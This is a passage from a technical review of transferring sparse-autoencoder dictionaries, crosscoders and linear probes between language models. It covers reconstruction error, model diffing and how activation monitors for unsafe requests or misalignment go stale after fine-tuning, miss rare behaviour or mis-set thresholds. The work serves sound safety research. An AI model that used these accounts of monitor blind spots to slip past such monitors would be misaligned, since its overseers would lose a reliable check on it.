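The tests so far check only the encoder. To see what a latent writes, we can multiply its decoder column by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. This gives the latent's logit weights, one per token. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should give high weights to words about bridges and San Francisco. Comparing the top twenty tokens in the two models takes seconds. The comparison is useful when the dictionary was transferred through a map. It will rarely show a difference when a fine-tuned model reuses the dictionary unchanged, because the decoder column is identical and the unembedding matrix is nearly so.

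Chen and colleagues combine the two sides of a latent in one number, the attribution correlation. At each token $t$, they multiply the latent's activation $z_i(t)$ by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next, $v_{i,t+1}$. They then correlate this product between the models:

$$\rho_i=\operatorname{Corr}_t\left(z_i^S(t)\,v^S_{i,t+1},\;\; z_i^T(t)\,v^T_{i,t+1}\right)$$

If the latent has activation 2 and gives the next token a weight of 0.5, the product is 1, so the latent raised the correct token's logit by about 1. The correlation between these products in the original and new models is high only if the latent is active in the same places and promotes the same tokens. It is negative if the latent now suppresses what it used to promote, which seems to be the case for a few of the mapped latents. However, logit weights capture only the latent's direct effect on the output. They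 leave out its effects through later layers, which can be most of the total effect for a middle-layer dictionary.

Chen and colleagues used this score to test which kinds of latent keep their meaning under a map. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content words. For example, a sentence about anomalies in Arizona's system became several sentences about broccoli. They classed a latent as structural if it was active somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, and as semantic otherwise. One structural latent responded to nouns after "the", and one semantic latent responded to geometry.

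Structural latents transferred fairly evenly and well from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while many semantic latents were near the top of the range and many near the bottom. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that structural latents tend to be active more often, and training a map on squared error favours preserving directions that vary on most tokens. They also suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific semantic directions, which a small model's dictionary wouldn't contain.

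The two categories partly reflect how often a latent is active, since one that is active on most sentences will be active in all six versions whatever it represents. The method also misclassifies some latents, such as one for the word "But", which counts as structural because every rewrite of a sentence kept the word. Despite these problems, a dictionary's average attribution correlation is a poor guide to any one semantic latent, because few semantic latents have correlations near the average. Anyone relying on a latent for deception or weapons would need to test that latent itself.

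Counting dead latents would have missed the drop in reconstruction quality. Between GPT-2 small and medium, the mapped dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.11 to 0.39, while dead latents stayed below 1 per cent. In the Pythia pair, FVU rose from 0.17 to 0.52, while dead latents fell from 5.2 to 2.9 per cent.

### One dictionary for a series of checkpoints

When the target is a sequence of training checkpoints, dictionaries trained separately on each one would number their latents differently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and all its checkpoints, then freezing it. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematical answers in a required format. The dictionary is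 at layer 27 of 28 and keeps 32 latents active.

Overlap with the starting model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, while FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Du and colleagues describe the drop in overlap as a turnover of about 28 per cent, but by the TopK formula, an overlap of 0.716 means that roughly 27 of the 32 latents stayed the same and about 17 per cent were replaced. The nearly constant FVU is only weakly reassuring, because the dictionary leaves just over half of the variance unexplained throughout.

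They also computed each latent's drift, the change in its mean activation between the first and last checkpoints. Only about ten latents drifted substantially. The tokens that activated them showed that the growing latents responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps, while the shrinking ones responded to the people, objects and units in the problems. Adding the directions of the growing latents to the starting model raised its share of correctly formatted right answers from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after the actual training. Accuracy regardless of format rose much less, from 27.5 to 33.3 per cent, so these latents mostly control how the model presents its answers. Adding random directions produced no comparable peak.

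*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents. Re-labeling all 65,000 latents after every update is therefore unnecessary. It makes sense to rank them by drift and start with those that drifted most, plus any that a monitor depends on.

Drift mixes two kinds of change, because a latent's mean activation rises if it is active more often or more strongly. Du and colleagues separate them by also tracking the firing rate. But their pooled dictionary was trained on the target's activations too, so their results don't show whether a dictionary trained only on the starting model would have worked. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) is stricter, training the dictionary only on the base model and applying it frozen to every checkpoint. However, it averages activations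 over 115 prompts before encoding them, which can hide latents that are active on only a few prompts, because the averaged activation may not reach their threshold.

### After further training of the dictionary

If the latents have drifted, a possible fix is to train the dictionary a little more on the target and keep the old labels. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each model was trained for five generations on text written by the previous generation, alongside a control trained for equally long on real text. The original dictionary fitted the models trained on generated text worse with each generation. Further training of the dictionary closed most of the reconstruction gap between these models and the controls.

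In Pythia, the individual latents did not recover. Classifiers limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse on the synthetic line than on the control, while classifiers using all the latents did about equally well on both. The information was still there but spread over more latents. Gemma showed no such lasting loss, and each line of models comes from a single training run, so this can happen when a dictionary is retrained, but it is not a general rule.

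Gupte and colleagues explain how latents can lose their meaning using a simplified dictionary that has no threshold. Suppose one latent holds a concept, $c$, and another holds something unrelated, $u$. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees and the new latents are $(c+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-u)/\sqrt2$. Adding them still recovers $c$, but neither one alone is a clean detector. The reconstruction is unchanged, so squared error does not penalise the rotation. The pressure towards sparsity in a real dictionary should resist it, though evidently not always. A dictionary that has had further training therefore needs its labels scored again on the target model, just like one carried over unchanged.

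## Finding target-model features the dictionary misses

The tests in the previous section can't detect a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Suppose the toy stream from the first section gains a third coordinate, which none of the three latents reads or writes. For the activation $(3, 0.5, 0)$, the latents are $(2,0,0)$ and the squared error is 0.25, as before. Now suppose fine-tuning adds a new concept to the target along the third coordinate, and the activation becomes $(3, 0.5, 4)$. The latents are still $(2,0,0)$, so overlap, correlation, firing rates and label scores are all perfect. Only the squared error changes, from 0.25 to 16.25.

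An old latent can also absorb part of a new concept. If the concept lies along $(1,0,1)$ and the target model adds two units of it, the activation becomes $(5, 0.5, 2)$. The first latent rises from 2 to 4, and the squared error is 4.25. Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that an old concept had become stronger.

To find such concepts, we have to look at the reconstruction error or train something new on the target.

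### The rank limit

As mentioned earlier, a dictionary carried up from a narrower model can reach at most $d_S$ dimensions of the target. This is because the carried encoder uses the target activation only through the product $M_{T\to S}\,h_T$. The matrix $M_{T\to S}$ has $d_S$ rows and $d_T$ columns, so if $d_T>d_S$ there are at least $d_T-d_S$ dimensions of directions $n$ with $M_{T\to S}\,n=0$. For any of them,

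$$W_{\text{enc}}\left(M_{T\to S}(h_T+n)+b_{T\to S}\right)+b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\left(M_{T\to S}\,h_T+b_{T\to S}\right)+b_{\text{enc}}.$$

Adding $n$ changes none of the latents, so the reconstruction stays the same and all of $n$ ends up in the error. The decoder is also limited, because its columns are $M_{S\to T}W_{\text{dec}}$, and each is a combination of the $d_S$ columns of $M_{S\to T}$. Reconstructions therefore lie in a subspace of at most $d_S$ dimensions, shifted by the bias, however many latents the source dictionary has.

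Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so a dictionary carried from the smaller model to the larger can't cover at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions, or 36 per cent. Chen and colleagues report an FVU of 0.21 for the original dictionary in the 2B model and 0.42 for the same dictionary carried to the 9B model. The loss gap rises from 0.50 to 0.85. They give no figure for a dictionary trained on the 9B model, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.42 was avoidable.

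They call the rank limit a partial explanation, and their other measurements suggest that it is often a small part. Mapping the 9B model's activations down to the 2B model and back, without a dictionary, raises the loss by 0.30, about a third of 0.85. That increase includes the effects of the rank limit and any other fault in the maps. For GPT-2 small and medium, the round trip raises the loss by only 0.04, while the carried dictionary raises it by 0.96.

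A covariance matrix of the target's activations gives a floor for the FVU. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, no dictionary confined to $d_S$ dimensions can do better than

$$\text{FVU}_{\min}=\frac{\sum_{i>d_S}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

If this is 0.02 and the carried dictionary has an FVU of 0.42, the rank limit isn't the main problem overall. It can still be the main problem for one concept, since an important direction may lie in the low-variance remainder. To check a native steering vector $v$, we can compute the share of its squared length that lies in the column space of $M_{S\to T}$. A random direction in Gemma 2 9B would score about $2304/3584$, or 64 per cent, so a concept that scores 64 per cent is no better than chance. A native probe needs the same check against the row space of $M_{T\to S}$.

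### Reading the error by token and context

The quickest search is to compute the error $e=h-\hat h$ at every token, sort the tokens by $\|e\|^2$, and read the contexts of those with the largest values. This takes a few passes through the target model and an afternoon of reading.

A raw list like this produces many false alarms, because some tokens are hard for every dictionary. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and that multiplying the small dictionary's error by a constant predicts the large one's well. To get a similar baseline for transfer, we can fit one constant $c$ between the source's errors and the target's on the same text, then sort tokens by how much the target's error exceeds $c$ times the source's. If $c=1.5$,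 a token with a source error of 10 and a target error of 15 is exactly as expected. A token with a source error of 40 and a target error of 120 is worth reading, because its target error is twice the expected 60.

Another useful measure is how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted such a function on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. They suspect that the linear part contains features the dictionary could have learned and didn't, while the rest is harder for any dictionary to represent. Consistent with this, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained specifically for clinical text left less linearly predictable error than the broad Gemma Scope ones. If a dictionary has a rank limit, the part of the activation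 outside the subspace it can write to passes into the error unchanged, apart from a constant, so that part of the error is always linear. A large linear share therefore suggests that more latents would help, but it doesn't show that the target has learned something the source lacks.

A dictionary can miss a faint concept with little increase in its reconstruction error. If the squared error at a typical token is 2,500, missing a new concept whose vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to the existing error adds 25, or 1 per cent. Ordinary variation between tokens would hide an increase that small.

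### Probing and steering with the error alone

If we have a specific concept in mind and some labelled examples, a probe is more sensitive. Since $h=\hat h+e$, we can train the same kind of probe on the activation $h$, the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $e$. If the probes work on the activation and the error but not on the reconstruction, the dictionary has missed the concept.

Detecting a concept in the dictionary's reconstruction error is, by itself, weak evidence that the dictionary missed it. Many dictionaries underestimate how strongly a latent should be active, which leaves a faint copy of the latent's direction in the error. A probe can detect that copy even when the dictionary has a good latent for the concept. When a probe fails on the error but succeeds on the reconstruction, the dictionary may still lack a single latent for the concept, because the probe can combine dozens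 of latents. The best single latent therefore needs a score as well. The source dictionary may also have missed the concept in the source model, which is worth testing before attributing the miss to the transfer.

The same idea works for a steering vector $v$. Subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction of $h$ from its reconstruction of $h+\alpha v$ and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the part of $v$ that passes through the dictionary. The remainder of $v$ goes into the error. Steering with each part, at strengths that cause equal side effects, shows which one changes the behaviour. The split depends on $h$ and $\alpha$ because latents switch on and off at their thresholds, so it should be averaged over many tokens.

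### Training extra latents on the error

Researchers can search for missing features without labels by freezing the transferred dictionary and training a small second one on its reconstruction errors. A person can then read the top-activating examples for each new latent. Training the second dictionary takes less compute than training a full one, but it still needs a large sample of the target model's activations.

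Engels and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B. The nonlinear one had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents than the linear one. So failing to find interpretable features in the error is weak evidence that the dictionary missed none.

Some of the extra latents will be near-copies of existing ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) inserted latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one for the same model. Latents with a cosine similarity to existing ones below 0.7 tended to reduce the squared error, while more similar latents tended to increase it because they were redundant. A cut-off of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable first filter. But the same result means that a small dictionary is incomplete even for its own model, so an extra latent in the target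 may represent something that the source model also represents but its dictionary never learned. The control is to train an equally large extra dictionary on the source's errors and check whether the latent appears there too.

### Matching against a native dictionary

A more thorough option is to train a full native dictionary and list the latents whose decoder directions match nothing in the transferred one. This gives up most of the savings from transfer. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion. Storing 8 billion activations from a single layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes.

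Unmatched latents are common even when nothing has changed because, as earlier sections showed, dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 native latents have no carried counterpart. If 3,500 of those also have no counterpart in a second native dictionary trained from a different seed, at most about 500 are unusual. Differences in width also cause false alarms, because a wider dictionary often splits one broad latent into several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also reports latents in the larger dictionary that each resemble several latents in the smaller one.

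A match can be misleading because two latents can write the same direction but be active on different text. Checking for this requires the token-by-token tests from the previous section.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is a sparse dictionary that researchers train on both models' activations at once, with one shared set of latent activations and a separate decoder for each model:

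$$\hat h_S=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^S+b_S,\qquad \hat h_T=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^T+b_T$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, and $d_j^S$ and $d_j^T$ are the directions it writes in the source and the target. If a concept exists only in the target, the source decoder has no use for it and $d_j^S$ should shrink to zero. The usual measure is the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^T\rVert-\lVert d_j^S\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^T\rVert,\lVert d_j^S\rVert)}\right)$$

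$\Delta_j$ is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the source direction is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and called a latent "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ was at least 0.9, which means its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

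The first crosscoders enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds $f_j(\lVert d_j^S\rVert+\lVert d_j^T\rVert)$ to the loss for every latent. The penalty can make shared concepts look chat-only in two ways.

**Complete shrinkage** can occur when the penalty erases a weak base direction. Suppose a simplified loss is squared error plus one unit of penalty per unit written. If a concept contributes 5 to the chat activation, the best value to write is 4.5. If it contributes 0.4 to the base activation, the best value is 0, because the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. The concept is still in the base model, but the dictionary has no base direction for it, and its information ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

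Because of **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder may report two model-specific concepts where there is one. Suppose the chat and base models both represent a concept by a direction of length 1, active with strength 3. One shared latent incurs a penalty of $3\cdot(1+1)=6$. A chat-only latent plus a base-only latent incur the same penalty, $3\cdot(0+1)+3\cdot(1+0)=6$, and reconstruct equally well, so the loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some probably reflect a real difference in how the two models use a concept.

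### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK crosscoder

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent is present in each model's activations, without relying on decoder lengths. For each latent they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits the activations:

$$\beta_j^{M}=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^T\!\cdot h_M(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^T\rVert^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2},\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{S}}{\beta_j^{T}}$$

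$M$ is either model and $i$ runs over tokens. They call this latent scaling. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. For example, suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and is active with strength 1 on four tokens. The chat activation contains 2 units of the direction on all four tokens, and the base activation contains 2 units on one of them and none on the rest. Then $\beta^T=2$, $\beta^S=0.5$ and $\nu=0.25$.

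Running the same calculation separately on the base model's error and its reconstruction distinguishes the two artifacts. The cause is shrinkage if the latent's direction appears in the error, and decoupling if it appears in the reconstruction, where other latents produce it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Real features overlap, so the choice of cut-offs matters. One clearly interpretable latent, active on questions about the model's own experiences, had a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, just under the cut-off.

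They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latent activations across a batch, $k$ per token on average, and has no penalty on decoder length. In the decoupling example, the shared latent uses one of those activations and the split version uses two, so training favours the shared one. The table compares the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. "False" means the ratio from latent scaling was above 0.6.

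| Target model | L1: target-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: target-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

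The false alarms under L1 are severe, and BatchTopK nearly removes them. In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no errors because it reported no target-only latents. That doesn't mean fine-tuning changed nothing, because 13 latents in the medical model still had scaling ratios below 0.2, and the relative norm alone would have missed them.

One cause is that crosscoder training favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active latents, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the same weakness with a loss that prioritises directions that change between the models. They tested it on 10 deliberately modified models, with changes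 such as implanted false facts, and report that it reliably found latents that caused the new behaviour.

Crosscoders don't need much compute for small models. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours per model to collect activations on one H100 processor, 10 hours to train each crosscoder on an older A100, and 6 H100 hours for latent scaling. But a crosscoder can't show whether a concept is new to the target or an old one that the target now uses in new places.

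### The patching test

Finding target-only latents doesn't show that they matter to the target's behaviour. To test this, Minder and colleagues add a set $A$ of latents to the base model's activation and feed the result to the chat model's remaining layers:

$$h_A=h_S+\sum_{j\in A} f_j\,d_j^T$$

They then measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. With no latents added, the divergence measures how far base activations are from producing chat behaviour. A set of latents that reduces the divergence more captures more of the difference between the models. When $A$ includes every latent, they also remove the base reconstruction to avoid counting shared concepts twice.

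The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over the first nine scored tokens. The 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents were then ranked by relative norm. On those early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm was useless, but ranking by latent scaling worked nearly as well as the relative-norm ranking did in BatchTopK. This is better validation than the table of false alarms, because the divergence doesn't depend on the scaling ratios.

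The opposite patch keeps the base reconstruction and adds only the chat model's reconstruction error, which makes it the most relevant test for missing features. Over full responses, this error-only patch did slightly better than using all the latents, but on the early tokens it did less than half as well. So the crosscoder's latents described how the chat model begins an answer but missed at least half of its new behaviour after that. The percentages can add to more than 100 because KL divergence isn't additive. The same test works for a dictionary carried over to a fine-tuned model, where the error-only patch shows how much of the target's new behaviour the latents leave out.

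*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post from the same project, tries a simpler tool: a dictionary trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the KL gap and its error recovered 30 per cent, while both figures were about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. I would use this method first for a fine-tuned target. It requires the two models to share coordinates, so unrelated models would first need a map between them, and the map's errors would look like differences between the models. The post also reports a failure relevant to carried dictionaries. Some latents of a base-model dictionary seemed chat-specific on the chat model's activations, but they were not interpretable.

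All of these searches need text in the chat format. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, did at least as well as using the more chat-specific half of the latents.

### Unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures by reserving some latents for each model from the start and setting their decoder directions in the other model to zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this method found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, usually with more false positives. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found several latents for pro-China narratives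 in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The ordinary crosscoder found a single pro-China latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

Because the method reserves latents for exclusive features, it will report some even if the two models are identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test each reported feature. They use a separately fitted linear map to translate its direction from one model to the other, steer both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are. They count the feature as exclusive if the effects differ. This test doesn't depend on the crosscoder, but a poor map would make shared features look exclusive.

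### Rare behaviour and average loss

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that missed chat features matter little for next-token prediction, which may well be right on average. But in the patching experiment, the divergence between base and chat behaviour was more than three times as large on the early response tokens as over full responses. Those few tokens often determine whether the model refuses, but a mean over long responses gives them little weight.

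Sampling makes this worse. Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on 1,024 responses. If a target behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of that size has about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1024}\approx 0.10$$

Training a native dictionary may not solve the problem either. Engels and colleagues cite work showing that a concept's frequency in the training text predicts whether a dictionary learns it, so the native and transferred dictionaries can both lack the same rare concept and still agree perfectly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest testing on targeted and multi-turn conversations. For a safety use, that means writing prompts that should trigger the behaviour, running the model on them with the dictionary spliced in, and reporting the KL divergence for each type of prompt and the tokens where it is highest.

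## Testing a carried probe: accuracy and causal use

A team that cares about one known concept, such as unsafe requests, can carry over a probe instead of a dictionary and measure its accuracy against labels. But high accuracy shows only that something in the target's activations varies with the concept. To find out whether the target uses it, the team has to intervene on the model.

### The test set

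The source model's labelled test set also works for the target when the labels depend only on the text, such as whether a review is positive. Whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on the model, so each target needs its own labels. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models the same 4,000 trivia questions and labelled each question by whether the model got it right in any of six tries. The models' labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Scoring a carried "knows the answer" probe with the source's labels would therefore partly measure how well it predicts what the source knows, rather than what the target knows.

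The test texts should also differ from the training texts in more than wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, carried probes for harmful requests, unchanged, from four base models to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger model R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Each test used a type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart, and Tsatsos used neither type to train the probe or to choose its layer.

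Testing a carried probe on a rare concept requires a large test set. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) carry probes without a map. They describe each activation by its angular distances to the activations for 300 or 600 anchor texts, which are the same for every model, so a probe trained on those distances in one model runs unchanged in another. One of their tests measures whether a probe can detect a model's own unsafe answers to 200 prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers about 1.5 per cent of the time, which leaves about three positive examples. The carried probe's AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe may be useless or fairly good. For another model, one of the three test sets contained no unsafe answers, so the AUROC was undefined.

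### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, while AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. This matters for transfer because a new model can shift all the scores. Suppose the probe's scores on the source model are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it. With a threshold of 0, accuracy is 84 per cent and AUROC is 0.92. If every score rises by 1.5 in the target model, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the probe now flags 99 per cent of the texts with the concept and 69 per cent of those without it. On a balanced test set, accuracy falls to 65 per cent. Moving the threshold to 1.5 brings it back to 84 per cent.

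Tsatsos's probes showed a similar pattern on OR-Bench, a second benchmark they had never seen. Their AUROC in the four distilled models differed from its value in the base models by −0.015 to +0.042. But at the default threshold, the distilled models' probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 29 to 42 per cent in the base models. A change of text can degrade a threshold's performance even more than a change of model. Within the base models, a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

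A transfer report should give the probe's AUROC, its accuracy with the source model's threshold, and its accuracy with a threshold refitted on a few labelled examples from the target model that are not in the test set. Without labels, researchers can set the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of text as it did in the source model. This assumes the concept is equally common in both models, which is doubtful if the label is "unsafe answer" and the target is a safer model.

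Refitting a carried probe's weights changes what the test measures. Chen and colleagues carried sparse probes, which read a few dictionary latents instead of the whole activation, from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. The frozen probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but not on the ones about code and language. Retraining the weights on the same latents restored native performance, so the latents still held the information, but the source model's weights no longer fit them.

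### The native probe as the ceiling

A carried probe can fail on a concept that the target model does represent. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on other models to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. On GPT-OSS-20B the carried probe scored 0.524, almost exactly chance, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785. Without the native probes, GPT-OSS would have seemed not to represent its own correctness at all. It was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a selection of its weights, but Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether that caused the failure.

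The same pattern appears after small updates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that frozen monitors mostly survive quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but often go stale after light fine-tuning. Usually the signal is still in the activations, but the probe's direction no longer lines up with it, and nobody would notice without testing the monitor again. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any change to the weights, then trying a label-free realignment of the activations, and retraining with labels only if that fails.

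The share of performance a carried probe keeps also depends on which native probe it is compared with. In Bakker and Louizos's mathematics test, averaged over the four models they used for development, the carried probe's AUROC was 0.780. A native probe on the same anchor distances scored 0.818, and an ordinary native probe on the activations scored 0.779. The carried probe therefore kept 88 per cent of the first native probe's above-chance performance and 100 per cent of the second's. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, it kept 81 and 78 per cent respectively. The stronger native probe is the fairer reference because it is closer to the best performance the target's activations allow.

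When the native probe's AUROC is near 1, the ratio also flatters the carried one. The $d'$ scale introduced earlier corrects for this, and its formula has a short derivation. Suppose both classes' scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $d'\sigma$ apart. Subtract the score of a random example without the concept from that of a random example with it. The difference has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so it is positive with probability

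$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The table shows what happens under this model when a carried probe loses exactly a third of the native probe's $d'$. In the last two columns, each probe's threshold is set so that the probe falsely flags 10 per cent of texts without the concept.

| Native AUROC | Carried AUROC | Above-chance AUROC kept | Concept texts caught, native | Concept texts caught, carried |
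|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.91 | 86% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 76% | 70% | 47% |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 68% | 29% | 22% |

The same loss looks smallest in the top row, where it would harm a monitor most. The carried probe keeps 86 per cent of the above-chance AUROC but misses 26 per cent of the cases instead of 5 per cent. Bakker and Louizos also found larger transfer losses in recall at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate than in AUROC. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so a team with a fixed tolerance for false alarms should measure recall directly at that tolerance.

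In one of Tsatsos's pairs, the carried probe had an AUROC of 0.897 in the distilled Llama model, and the native probe had 0.930. The carried probe reached 92 per cent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC but 86 per cent of its $d'$.

The angle between the two models' directions can't replace these scores. Distillation rotated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one by 30 to 35 degrees. If the probes had lost separation only through that rotation, they would have kept 82 to 86 per cent of their $d'$, which is the cosine of the angle. They kept 88 to 98 per cent, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, so part of the rotation may not have affected the probes.

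### What a good probe may be reading

A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. To test for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on only the characters of the prompts. On XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share vocabulary, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench it had 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, so the weakest probe was only 0.03 ahead. The probes also flagged 0 to 3 per cent of ordinary instructions but about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which shows that they partly detect how a prompt sounds.

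Successful transfer does not rule out the possibility that the probe detects alarming words rather than harm. Both models read the same text, so both will represent the alarming words in it, and a probe for those words should carry over at least as well as a probe for harm. If anything, very smooth transfer between unrelated models is a reason to run the text-only baseline.

Even a probe that reads the right concept may be reading information that the target model computes but doesn't use. This is acceptable for monitoring, but anyone who wants to steer with the probe's direction, or expects the probe to keep working when the model is under pressure to hide something, needs evidence that the direction affects the target's behavior.

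### Removing the direction

The most common test of use removes the probe's direction from the activations. With the direction scaled to unit length, $\hat w$, the intervention is

$$h'=h-(\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w,$$

and researchers then measure how much the target's behaviour changes. If it hardly changes, they conclude that the model doesn't need the direction.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that removing the direction a probe reads doesn't necessarily remove the information. Suppose an activation stores a binary fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model. Jiang tested this on models trained for tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. A probe refitted after the ablation recovered its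 original accuracy in every case examined. For example, accuracy was 1.000 before and after in a transformer on the bracket task. In that task, removing the direction still reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third. Since the information was still there, a large drop shows that the model relied on the removed copy, but doesn't prove that it needs the information.

Jiang's alternative is an older method, iterative nullspace projection. You fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Then you delete the whole subspace while the model runs and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, deleting the probe subspace reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while deleting the random subspaces reduced it by less than 3 per cent. One of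 these cases had looked inert under the single-direction test, with a drop of 0.02 per cent.

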